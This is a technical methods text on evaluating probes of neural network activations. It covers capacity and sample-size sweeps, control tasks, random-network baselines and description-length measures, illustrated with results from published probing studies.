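Real activations may outperform a random baseline at one probe setting but not at another. A more flexible probe might extract the property from the random features too, or it might overfit the real ones. A capacity sweep checks for this by repeating the evaluation with weaker and stronger probes.

### What to vary

| Quantity | From weak to strong | What to watch for |
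|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Large λ to zero | Low-variance directions lose their weight first |
| Rank of the weight matrix | 1 to the number of outputs | Has no effect if the probe has one output |
| Principal components or random projections | A few to d | Changes the information the probe receives |
| Hidden width | 0 to 1,000 units or more | Wide probes need more careful training |
| Depth | No hidden layer to two or three | Usually changes the number of weights too |

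For a linear probe on a yes-or-no property, the regularization penalty is usually the best quantity to sweep. It changes capacity smoothly, leaves the input unchanged, and can be plotted as effective degrees of freedom. Sweeping rank is useful only for probes with many outputs, because a probe with one output has a single weight vector. With 45 part-of-speech tags, for example, a probe with a rank-10 weight matrix reduces each activation vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags.

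Sweeping the number of principal components is riskier, because dropping components can remove the signal as well as reduce the probe's capacity. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets and probed them for the number of brackets open at each point. A ridge probe on all 64 coordinates reached an R² of 0.44, but a probe on the first ten components reached only 0.08. The property lies mostly outside the directions of highest variance, so someone who swept only the number of components might wrongly conclude that it needs a complex probe.

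Sharma and colleagues used their sweep to test whether overfitting explained why their probes failed on sequences that were longer or more deeply nested than the training ones. R² on those sequences stayed below zero at every penalty and number of components they tried, so limiting the probe's capacity did not solve the problem.

### How to run the sweep

1. Fix the settings, and the rule for choosing among them, before looking at any scores. A reasonable grid for hidden width is 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 units, where 0 means a linear probe.
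2. At every setting, train one probe on the real task, one on the control task and one on the real labels with random features, such as those of an untrained network.
3. For each of these probes, use validation examples to tune whatever the sweep does not vary, such as the penalty or the learning rate.
4. Repeat multilayer probes with several random seeds, since their starting weights affect the result.
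5. Plot training and test accuracy against capacity, with confidence intervals for the paired difference between real and random features.
6. If the conclusion rests on a single setting, choose it by validation accuracy. Taking the highest point of the test curve would bias the result, just as picking the best layer does.

Tuning the regularisation penalty at each width can cancel some of the added capacity. A probe with 1,024 hidden units and a heavy penalty may be no more flexible than one with 16. Its training accuracy on the control labels shows how much it can memorise.

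### Hewitt and Liang's sweep

Hewitt and Liang's sweep is still a good example to follow. They used the two tasks described earlier, tagging parts of speech and finding each word's grammatical parent, with activations from ELMo's first layer. They reduced the probes' rank or hidden width from 1,000 to as little as 2 for tagging and 5 for finding parents. In separate runs, they varied dropout, weight decay, the number of training steps and the number of training sentences. For each probe, they then picked by hand a setting with both high accuracy on the real task and high selectivity, which is how far that accuracy exceeds accuracy on the control task.

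Each cell below gives real accuracy, with selectivity in brackets.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Hand-picked setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2% (26.0) | 97.1% (29.8) | 97.0% (33.0) |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3% (4.5) | 97.5% (4.1) | 97.2% (16.6) |
| Part of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3% (4.2) | 97.4% (3.4) | 97.2% (15.4) |
| Parent, bilinear | 89.0% (6.6) | 90.4% (16.7) | 91.0% (7.9) |
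| Parent, one hidden layer | 92.3% (−0.7) | 93.8% (0.7) | 90.5% (6.2) |
| Parent, two hidden layers | 93.9% (1.9) | 94.7% (1.3) | 92.8% (3.0) |

A hand-picked probe with one small hidden layer was only 0.1 points less accurate at tagging than the 1,000-unit probe, while its control accuracy was much lower, at 80.6% compared with 92.8%. (The paper gives the small probe's width as 10 units in one place and 45 in another.) The extra units therefore helped the probe memorise words but added almost nothing on the real task. Even the small probe memorised more than the full linear probe, which reached 71.2% on the control task.

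Dropout was the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, but it did not reliably reduce memorisation. It slightly lowered selectivity in the tagging probes with hidden layers, but raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7, more than twice that of the hand-picked setting. The paper's claim that the hand-picked settings always beat dropout is therefore wrong for the bilinear probe. Stopping training early hardly changed selectivity on tagging but improved it for multilayer probes on parents. Evaluators who use either method should measure control accuracy to see whether it worked.

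On parents, weight decay raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its real accuracy by 1.8 points.

Hewitt and Liang chose these settings using the same development set on which they reported the scores. This makes little difference with a large set of annotated sentences, but with 100 statements, luck could add a few points to the chosen setting's score.

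### A key to the curves

| Shape | What it supports | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Real and control accuracy rise together | Memorisation may explain the stronger probe's extra accuracy | The property needs a nonlinear probe, and control accuracy rises as a side effect |
| Real accuracy rises alone | The activations hold information that the weaker probe could not extract | The control labels do not recur in the test set, so control accuracy cannot rise |
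| Real accuracy peaks early and falls | The stronger probes overfit | One fixed penalty for all settings, or an unregularised probe near N = d |
| Real accuracy is flat | A simple probe is enough | The task is too easy, or the penalty cancels the added capacity |
| The gap over random features closes | Training made the property easier to extract, but a strong probe can do without that help | Both scores are near 100%, where any gap must be small |

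**Real and control accuracy can rise together**, as they did in the parent task when Hewitt and Liang removed weight decay from the probe with one hidden layer. Real accuracy rose from 90.5% to 92.3%, and control accuracy rose from 84.3% to 93.0%. The curves alone cannot show how much of the 1.8-point gain in real accuracy came from memorisation. Scoring the probes only on words absent from the training set would help here too.

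**Real accuracy rises alone.** Before interpreting this pattern, an evaluator should check that the control accuracy could have risen. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. The probes predicted task progress, the share of time remaining, which runs from 1 at the start of a task to 0 at the end. They trained probes with hidden widths from 0 to about 1,000 on true and shuffled labels, and found a large gap between the two even for the wide probes. They took this as evidence that progress is a meaningful property of the layer.

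But they shuffled the labels across individual moments and kept whole trajectories on one side of the split, so no probe, however wide, can predict the shuffled labels on new trajectories. Since progress runs evenly from 1 to 0, the best strategy is to predict 0.5 every time, for an average error of 0.25. A probe that predicts progress well will beat this at any width. The gap therefore confirms there is a signal but does not test for memorisation. A control that gave each target object a random label could have tested for it, because the same objects recur across trajectories.

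Bhardwaj and colleagues found a more serious weakness by changing the object named in the instruction. Their linear probe had reached an R² of 0.95, but its predictions barely changed when the object did. The probe had probably learned to predict progress from the images alone, which a width sweep would not have revealed.

They also compared the activations with the model's raw inputs, training a linear probe on 50 episodes of each. On episodes from outside the training distribution, R² was 0.807 for the activations and about −2,628 for the raw inputs. They concluded that progress cannot be linearly recovered from the raw inputs. But an R² this low means the predictions were far out of range, and the training procedure they describe has no penalty to prevent that. A probe with a strong enough penalty would predict roughly the average and score near zero. They should have swept the capacity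 of the raw-input probe too before drawing that conclusion.

If real accuracy stays flat as the probe grows, that does not show that the network uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained a network to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, then probed it for whether a string contained the letter c. In one version of the data, they inserted the c's at random, so that the c's were irrelevant to the network's task. Probes with one or two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units all scored well above chance, and the larger ones were not necessarily more accurate. The network had kept information irrelevant to its task, and even a small probe could extract it.

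**The gap over random features narrows when the probe has a hidden layer.** Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word representations as input. In predicting each word's syntactic parent, ELMo's first layer beat this baseline by 9.8 points with a bilinear probe (89.7% against 79.9%) and by 6.0 points with a hidden layer (92.5% against 86.5%). On part-of-speech tagging, the lead shrank from 0.9 to 0.2 points.

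Measured by error rate instead of accuracy, ELMo's relative advantage on parents was nearly the same with both probes. The baseline made 1.95 times as many errors as ELMo with the bilinear probe and 1.80 times as many with the hidden layer. On tagging, however, the ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.07, so the stronger probe made up for most of the benefit of training. Evaluators should therefore check error rates as well as accuracy when scores are high.

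### Noisy labels and the number of components

A curve that peaks early and then falls can look like evidence that the best probe uses only a few directions. Wang and Zhang (2026) produced very large peaks of this kind in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*. They trained linear probes on features from three networks pretrained on ImageNet to sort 5,000 small pictures into ten classes. In most runs, they made 20% or 40% of the training labels wrong but left the test labels correct. They varied how many principal components the probe received and kept the penalty at its default value.

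With correct labels, using all or nearly all the components worked best. With noisy labels, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number and then fell. In the most extreme case, EfficientNet-B0 with 40% noise, the probe reached 49.0% accuracy with all 1,280 features and 85.0% with 60 components, close to the 88.8% it reached with correct labels.

Part of this gain came from giving the probe fewer dimensions, since random projections provided roughly 40% to 75% of the gain from principal components, including 27 of the 36 points in the extreme case. The rest came from keeping the right directions. In all three networks, the first 40 components contained at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages, so the discarded components were useful mainly for fitting wrong labels.

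Once the penalty is tuned, the peak is no longer a reason to use few components. Wang and Zhang set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose settings and trained on the other 4,000. Accuracy for EfficientNet-B0 with 40% noise was as follows:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| All features, default penalty | 50.2% |
| Chosen number of components, default penalty | 84.1% |
| Chosen number of components, tuned penalty | 85.3% |
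| All features, tuned penalty | 85.9% |

The tuned probe on all features did best in all six combinations of network and noise level, beating the tuned probe on components by 0.6 to 2.7 points. It also beat the best random projections from the main experiment by more than four points each time, despite having fewer training images. The early peak therefore occurred mostly because the default penalty was too weak for so many wrong labels. So Wang and Zhang recommend their sweep as a diagnostic and ordinary penalty tuning as the better way to build a probe.

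The size of the effect may not carry over to language-model probes. The noise was artificial, and the training set had about four to ten times as many images as features. On a similar dataset with 100 classes, 20% noise produced no peak, and 40% noise produced a gain of only 1.7 points. The experiment also used clean validation labels. A researcher with uncertain labels, such as labels for deception, might have to collect clean ones separately.

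### Random projections of the compact and diffuse representations

Projecting two representations to the same number of dimensions can make an unfair comparison worse. The compact and diffuse representations both have 4,096 coordinates and allow at most 84% accuracy, but noise fills 16 dimensions in the compact one and all 4,096 in the diffuse one. Suppose a researcher with 100 training examples projects each representation onto k random directions and trains a difference-in-means probe on the result.

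In the diffuse representation, the projection keeps on average k/4,096 of the squared distance between the class means, while the noise still has unit variance in each remaining dimension. The earlier accuracy formula becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k/4096}{\sqrt{k/4096+k/100}}\right).$$

For k = 256, this is $\Phi(0.0625/\sqrt{0.0625+2.56})=\Phi(0.039)$, or about 51.5%. The compact representation has only 16 noisy dimensions, far fewer than 256, so the projection shrinks all distances within them by roughly the same factor. This does not affect the predictions, and accuracy stays near 82%.

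| Random dimensions | Compact | Diffuse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 74% | 50.4% |
| 64 | 80% | 50.8% |
| 256 | 82% | 51.5% |
| 1,024 | 82% | 53.1% |
| 4,096 | 82% | 56.1% |

When both probes have 256 input dimensions, the gap between them is about 30 points, up from 26. The projection has also removed information from the diffuse representation, so even with unlimited training data, a probe on its 256 dimensions could reach only about 60%.

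The diffuse curve has no early peak, although the probe has far more dimensions than examples. Each added dimension brings noise and an equal share of the signal, and the added signal helps accuracy more than the added noise hurts it. Cutting dimensions without using the labels helps only when the remaining dimensions hold more than their share of the signal. In the compact representation, the first 16 principal components keep accuracy at 82%, compared with 74% for 16 random dimensions. Principal components outperform random projections in the image experiment for the same reason.

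### A bottleneck curve with a floor and a ceiling

A capacity curve is easier to interpret when the plot also shows the lowest and highest scores the method could get. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes such plots for systems that use brain scans to reconstruct what a person is seeing or hearing. The scan guides a generative model, which can produce convincing images even when it gets very little information from the scan.

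Mayo and colleagues measured how much of the brain scan a system needs by compressing the scan to L numbers with a learned linear map and varying L. To estimate the floor on performance, they replaced the brain data with random numbers and repeated the training and reconstruction. To estimate the ceiling for the image systems, they gave the generative model the correct internal codes for each picture, as if the decoder had predicted them perfectly.

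The image system BrainDiffuser starts from about 14,000 measurements of the visual cortex. With only 50 numbers instead, it achieved between 75% and 100% of its original score on four measures of image quality. Even those 50 numbers were partly redundant, since about 16 principal components accounted for 95% of their variance. The system was therefore using a small part of the recorded signal.

Such percentages are less impressive when the random baseline is high. Suppose the baseline scores 0.60, the full system 0.80 and the compressed one 0.76. The compressed system keeps 95% of the full system's score but only 80% of its improvement over the baseline. The random baseline was high for the image systems because the generative models had already learned what typical pictures look like.

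The method works less well when the full system barely beats the baseline. One system that reconstructs language from brain scans scored close to its random baseline and needed a bottleneck of 1,000 numbers to recover half of its performance on one measure. Mayo and colleagues caution that the bottleneck size can be exaggerated in such cases. The 1,000 numbers had an effective dimension of only about 5 to 20, so they are weak evidence that the system used much more of the brain signal.

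The random-feature curve provides a floor for the probe's score, and the best score from any method on the same labels, including a text classifier, can serve as a rough ceiling. If a rank-10 probe scores 78%, random features 70% and the best available method 80%, the probe's eight-point lead over random features covers most of the ten-point gap between floor and ceiling.

### Does a multilayer probe reveal nonlinear encoding?

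When a multilayer probe beats a linear one, researchers often conclude that the network encodes the property nonlinearly. Another possibility is that the probe computed the property itself. Suppose a network represents two facts, a and b, along separate directions, each with the value 1 or −1. The property of interest is whether they agree, so its label is the product ab. A linear probe scores 50%, because each fact alone says nothing about whether they agree. A probe with four hidden units can be perfect, since

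$$ab=\tfrac12\big(|a+b|-|a-b|\big)$$

and each absolute value needs two ReLU units. The activations do contain enough information to determine the answer, but the network may never have compared the two facts.

One proposed test uses selectivity. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for each word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. They used a linear probe and a probe with 64 hidden units, and for the control task they gave each distinct word form a random label. They then subtracted the linear probe's selectivity from the multilayer probe's. This difference can also be written as

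$$\big(\text{real}_{\text{multi}}-\text{real}_{\text{linear}}\big)-\big(\text{control}_{\text{multi}}-\text{control}_{\text{linear}}\big),$$

which is the gain from the hidden layer on the real task minus its gain on the control task.

The difference was negative on average for both properties. It was consistently negative for lexemes, even though the multilayer probe was more accurate on the real task. Li and Subramani conclude that some of the multilayer probe's extra accuracy reflects memorisation.

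If adding a hidden layer improves accuracy less on the real task than on the control task, that does not rule out nonlinear encoding. Suppose the layer raises real accuracy from 80% to 86% and control accuracy from 50% to 70%. The difference in improvement is −14 points, but all six points of improvement on the real task could still come from nonlinear structure. Control tasks are also generally harder than real ones, which leaves more room for improvement.

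The lexeme task is also problematic because a word form nearly always determines its lexeme. A probe can therefore solve the real task in much the same way as the control task, by identifying the word and retrieving its memorised label. Selectivity for lexemes was close to zero in all the languages, but such similar tasks would be expected to produce this result whether or not the encoding is linear.

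The multilayer probe may also have been smaller than the linear one. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 possible lexemes, a linear probe has about 4.1 million weights. A probe with 64 hidden units has about 326,000, because the coordinates connect to the lexemes only through those units. The two probes differ in both rank and the shape of their decision boundaries, and only a sweep over hidden width can separate the effects of these differences.

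Comparing with an untrained network is a better test of whether training created the nonlinear structure. Suppose adding a hidden layer to the probe improves accuracy by ten points on the trained network. If it also adds ten points on the untrained one, the probe is probably doing the computation. If it adds only one point there, training has at least arranged the information so that a small nonlinear probe can use it. Even then, the trained network may only have made a and b easier to read. Testing whether it combines them requires intervening on the activations.

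### The dispute over capacity

Researchers disagree about whether to limit a probe's capacity. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that probing estimates mutual information, which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. On this view, a probe's capacity does not change the quantity it estimates, and the best probe is the one with the closest estimate. Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, take the same view and argue that larger probes are likely to give better estimates.

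The argument rests on an inequality. Let L be a probe's expected log loss on new examples, which measures how surprised it is by the correct labels. No probe can have a lower loss than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known, so

$$I(Y;h)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid h)\ \ge\ H(Y)-L,$$

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and I(Y; h) is the mutual information. For a balanced yes-or-no label, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a linear probe has a loss of 0.6 bits, the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the label. If a multilayer probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, they contain at least 0.7. The lower loss gives the better estimate, however complicated the probe.

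The inequality holds for the expected loss on new data, not for the training loss. A probe that has memorised 500 random labels may have a training loss of zero, which would wrongly suggest a full bit of information. On held-out examples, it may make confident mistakes and have a loss above 1 bit, which makes the bound negative and useless. With few examples, the highest-capacity probe can therefore give the worst estimate. The probe that predicts best on new data gives the tightest bound, and at small N this is often a simple probe with a well-chosen penalty.

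The other side holds that the amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. According to Ravichander and colleagues, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov propose ease of extraction as the criterion for choosing a probe. Hewitt and Liang have a similar motivation. They point out that if a representation preserves all of its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

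Activations cannot hold more information than the input, so a perfect probe would score at least as well on raw text as on any layer. It would also score as well on an untrained network that preserved all the input's information as on a trained one. The gap between trained and random features therefore tends to close as the probe's capacity grows, provided there is enough data. To find out what training contributed, an evaluator has to measure how easily a probe can extract the information, because the amount of information may not differ.

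Choi and colleagues illustrated the difference by probing XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers, for which of 76 words a recording contained. The linear probe's estimate of the information about the word peaked in the middle layers. The true amount can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer, so the middle layers had made the word easier for a linear probe to read without adding information about it. They then used the rest of the network as the probe, fine-tuning all the layers above the one they were studying. This gave higher estimates than the linear probe, with a steep drop near the end, where few layers remained to fine-tune.

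The two positions suit different claims. Researchers who claim that a network's activations do not contain a property, for example after an attempt to erase it, should try the strongest probes the data can support, because a linear probe may have missed it. A claim that training made a property easy to read calls for evidence that a simple probe succeeds on the trained network and does clearly worse on the untrained one.

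## Sweeping the number of training examples

A probe needs fewer labelled examples when a property is easier to extract. A sample-size sweep measures this by repeating the evaluation with different numbers of training examples, N, for both the real features and the random-feature baseline. Plotting held-out accuracy against N gives a learning curve for each. The gap between the curves can be much larger at a few hundred examples than at a few thousand, and sometimes its sign differs between the two.

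### How to draw the curves

1. Set aside a test set, as large as the data allow, and use it at every N.
2. Shuffle the other examples and train on the first 50, the first 100, the first 200 and so on. Keep the classes balanced and related items together.
3. Use the same subsets for the real features and for the baseline.
4. At each N, tune the penalty and choose the layer again, using only those N examples.
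5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with about 20 shuffles, and plot the mean and range against N on a log scale.

Within a shuffle, each subset contains the smaller ones, so changes in accuracy along its curve come from the added examples and not from a wholly new sample. The range across shuffles shows how much accuracy depends on which examples are drawn. This range is too narrow for large subsets because they overlap across shuffles. For example, two random draws of 800 examples from a pool of 1,000 share about 640.

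More shuffles don't reduce the error that comes from the test set's limited size. With 1,000 test items, that error alone is about ±2.5 points at an accuracy of 80%. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports an unusually complete sweep, with ten values of N from 32 to a million, three random seeds for each, and 36,000 test examples per dataset. A researcher with only 1,000 labelled statements might keep 400 for testing and sweep N from 40 to 600.

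The penalty needs retuning at each N because its best value changes. For ridge regression on isotropic features, the best penalty is proportional to 1/N, so a penalty that suits 100 examples is ten times too strong for 1,000. Omitting the penalty would bring back the error peak near N = d. The examples used for tuning also count towards N. A probe trained on 50 examples and tuned on 500 more has used 550 labels, and plotting it at N = 50 makes the property look easier to learn than it is.

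### The compact and diffuse representations with more data

With k noisy dimensions, the accuracy formula for the difference-in-means probe reduces to $\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+k/N}\big)$, where k is 16 for the compact representation and 4,096 for the diffuse one. The last column of the table shows a third representation, which has 16 noisy dimensions like the compact one, but its class means lie 0.27 from the midpoint instead of 1. No probe can exceed 61% accuracy on it, compared with 84% on the other two.

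| N | Compact | Diffuse | Weak signal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 82% | 56% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 67% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 80% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 84% | 61% |

The compact and diffuse representations hold the same information about the property, and the 26-point gap between them at N = 100 would shrink to 4 points with 100 times as many labels. Suppose the compact one came from a trained network and the diffuse one from an untrained network, and a report on them stopped at N = 100. A paired test on 1,000 test items would leave no doubt that the gap was real, and both probes would have the same input dimension and a well-tuned penalty. The report would probably conclude, wrongly, that training had put the property into the activations and that the untrained network barely carried it.

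The diffuse and weak representations both score 56%, so a reader of the same report could not tell them apart. With 10,000 examples, the diffuse representation is 19 points ahead. A low score at one value of N may mean that the signal is weak or hard to find, and telling which requires more data.

The formula depends only on k/N, so the diffuse probe needs 256 times as many examples as the compact one to reach any given accuracy. Reaching 80% takes about 39 examples with the compact representation and about 9,950 with the diffuse one. On a log scale, the diffuse curve is the compact curve shifted to the right.

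Real learning curves can differ in both position and ceiling. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true factual statements from false ones in seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, and measured the error as 1 − AUROC. They fitted each model's results with the curve

$$E(N)=E_\infty+(0.5-E_\infty)\,\frac{N_0}{N+N_0},$$

where $E_\infty$ is the error with unlimited labels and $N_0$ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway there from chance. For the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, $N_0$ was about 8,200. For the largest, with 72 billion, it was 240.

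At N = 500, these fits imply an AUROC of about 0.80 for the largest model and 0.52 for the smallest. With a million labels, the smallest model's probe reached 0.82, which is better than the largest model's at 500. Someone with only 500 labels might therefore wrongly conclude that the smallest model has almost no representation of truth. The largest model's probe reached 0.94 with a million labels, so the gap between the models shrank from about 0.28 to 0.12.

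Wu and Wei also found that the better type of probe depends on the number of training examples. A linear probe on the last token needed fewer labels to approach its ceiling than a larger probe that reads every layer at every token, but the larger probe overtook it when there were many labels.

Too little training data can also create a lead that disappears when more is added. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) studied models that turn a text description into human movement by removing noise step by step. At each step, such a model has a current estimate of the finished movement, and the paper tested whether the model's layers hold physical information that this estimate lacks. A pilot study with 256 movements suggested that they do, but Ghorbani now attributes that result to a shortage of training data. With about 3,000 movements per model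 and equal tuning, adding a layer's activations to the estimate improved predictions of balance and flight by at most 0.01. For the speed at which jumping bodies fall, a gain of about 0.08 in R² remained in the early steps of one type of model, so its layers do seem to hold some physical information that the estimate lacks.

Learning curves may also cross. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared three sets of features for recognising handwritten digits. With 60 labelled images, probes had the lowest loss (0.70) on features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits, and the highest (1.54) on raw pixels. With about 32,000 images, the autoencoder features gave the highest loss (0.13), and the loss on raw pixels had fallen to 0.10. The autoencoder had probably made the main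 differences between digits easy to find but discarded details that help with the hard cases.

### Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks

The best-known comparison of trained and untrained networks across sample sizes is *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018). It predates most work on transformers and used LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and language modelling, and left another with random weights as a baseline. They then used probes with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech (45 possible tags) and its supertag, a more detailed category that specifies how the word combines with its neighbours (1,327 possible tags).

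Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on all the labelled sentences, 10% of them, and 1% (roughly 400 sentences). They also scored a rule that ignores the network and gives each word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table shows results for their best language model, trained on 63 million sentences, and the better of two untrained LSTMs, each at its best recurrent layer.

| Task | Labelled data | Language model | Untrained LSTM | Most frequent tag |
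|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 89.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 81.8% |
| Supertag | 100% | 93.1% | 85.4% | 71.6% |
| Supertag | 10% | 90.1% | 77.0% | 68.3% |
| Supertag | 1% | 83.9% | 62.0% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, the untrained network trailed by only 3 points on parts of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the labels, it trailed by 20 and 22 points, and it scored below the most-frequent-tag rule on both tasks, though only slightly on supertags.

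Zhang and Bowman suggest that the probe on the untrained network succeeds by memorisation. An LSTM's activations at one word depend on the words around it, so a probe trained on enough labels could memorise the tags that go with particular combinations of words. With few labels, the training data contain too few combinations for this to work.

To test this idea, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations at a given position, choosing among about 1,000 moderately common words. The untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. The untrained networks therefore contained the information that memorisation requires. This information was harder to read from the trained networks, so their better tagging must come from something else. But the test does not show that the tagging probes used this information.

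In the full results, a probe trained with 1% of the labels on the untrained network's word embeddings, which identify only the word, scored about 79% on parts of speech, compared with 74.5% one layer higher. With all the labels, the probe scored 90% on the embeddings and 94% on the layer above. The random layer mixes the neighbouring words into each vector. The results suggest that this is mostly extra noise for a probe with few examples, as in the diffuse representation, but becomes useful context with many examples.

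### Test items that repeat the training data

If memorisation explains the untrained networks' success, they should do much worse on words absent from the probe's training data. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) tested this on 17 datasets for tasks such as tagging words, finding names and labelling phrases. It compared the language models BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised copies, first on the full test sets and then without the items a probe could have memorised.

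In some datasets, most test items also appeared in the training data. For newspaper text with part-of-speech tags, the paper reports that 97.1% of test items occurred in the training data with a single label. That figure probably includes all test items that occurred there, whatever their labels, because the most-frequent-tag rule was right only 89.9% of the time on the same kind of data. In a dataset about relations between pairs of nouns, the figure was 3.4%.

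On the newspaper data, probes with one hidden layer originally scored about 97% on BERT and 83% on its random copy. On the filtered items, they scored 84% and 49%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35. Scores fell proportionally more for the random networks than for the trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. But when the task was to decide whether two words in the newspaper text are grammatically linked, the gap shrank slightly, from about 8 points to 7. Repeated items therefore explain part of the random networks' success, but how much varies by task.

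Filtering also favours the trained network. Most of the remaining words appeared in its pretraining data, whereas a random network represents an unfamiliar word as just an unfamiliar vector. This advantage is fair if the claim is that pretraining taught the network about words, but it means the larger gap does not measure memorisation alone.

Repeated items are a particular problem in a sample-size sweep because the share of test items that also occur in the training set grows with N. The baseline's curve may rise for this reason alone, unless the split keeps all occurrences of an item on the same side.

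### What a small-sample gap is evidence for

Zhang and Bowman treat the gap with few labels as the informative one, because with many labels a probe can score well by memorising. The worked example seems to suggest the opposite, since the gap at N = 100 is 26 points even though nothing repeats and the two representations hold equal information.

Which gap matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that training made a property easier to learn, the gap at small N is direct evidence for it, and a near-tie at large N does not count against it. Zhang and Bowman's main conclusion is a claim of this kind. They recommend language modelling as a source of features for syntactic tasks, and a tagger that reaches 94.8% from 1% of the labels strongly supports this recommendation.

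Only a gap that persists at large N supports the claim that the untrained activations lack the information, and then only for the kind of probe used. The test items also have to be new, or memorisation may close the gap. For someone choosing features for a detector, the relevant N is the number of labels that will be available.

How easily a probe learns a property depends partly on the noise in the representation. Training could make a representation more compact by suppressing variation unrelated to the property, which would greatly improve the learning curve without changing the signal. Comparing several unrelated properties can help detect this. If they all become easier to learn by a similar amount, training has probably made the representation more compact in general.

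### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a way to combine the many scores in a learning curve into one. Suppose a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe predicts the labels well, the message can be short, because a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives it.

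The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, though. The online code solves this by training the probe on labels already sent. The sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all N labels have arrived. The total length is

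$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, and $t_S=N$. Voita and Titov put the block boundaries at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time, up to 100% of the data.

The probe that encodes a block has not been trained on it, so the block's code length is the probe's held-out log loss at one training size, multiplied by the number of labels in the block. The sum of these code lengths approximates the area under the learning curve for log loss, so a representation that lets the probe learn quickly gets a short code. Large training sizes still get most of the weight in this sum, because the probe trained on half the data encodes the other half.

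For example, if the compact and diffuse representations are each used to encode 10,000 labels, with boundaries at 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the probes give well-calibrated probabilities, the first 100 labels take 100 bits with either representation. The next 900 take about 505 bits with the compact representation and 885 with the diffuse one, and the last 9,000 take about 4,670 and 7,840. The totals are roughly 5.3 and 8.8 kilobits, compared with 10 without a probe. After training on all 10,000 examples, the two probes would differ by only four points in accuracy, but the code lengths also reflect how quickly each probe improved with more training examples.

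Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which transmits the probe itself as well as the labels. Weights that must be specified more precisely take more bits to transmit, so a simple rule takes fewer bits than a large table of memorised cases. The two codes mostly gave similar results.

They tested both on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task, in which each word has a fixed random tag. The probes had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and took ELMo activations as input. The table gives the length of the online code. Sending the labels without a probe would have taken over 5,000 kilobits.

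| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 1, the accuracies on the real and control tasks differ by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control tags, which are random and depend only on the word, while real tags also depend on context. The control tags still have the longer code, because the probe has to learn them word by word. With the variational code, the probe is also larger for the control task. At layer 1, training pruned the inputs to the probe's second and third weight layers to 55 and 35 units for the real task, but only to 272 and 260 for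 the control task.

Voita and Titov argue that code length is also more stable than accuracy. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task for eight of ten probe sizes, while the control task had the longer code for all ten. Although this ranking was stable, the code lengths varied with probe size, from 477 to 790 kilobits for the control task at layer 1, so a single ratio of control to real code length is only a rough guide.

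Their second experiment compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights above them. For parts of speech at layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo and 95.7% with the copy, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. For labelling phrases, accuracy was 86.4% and 77.6%, and the codes were 570 and 1,081 kilobits.

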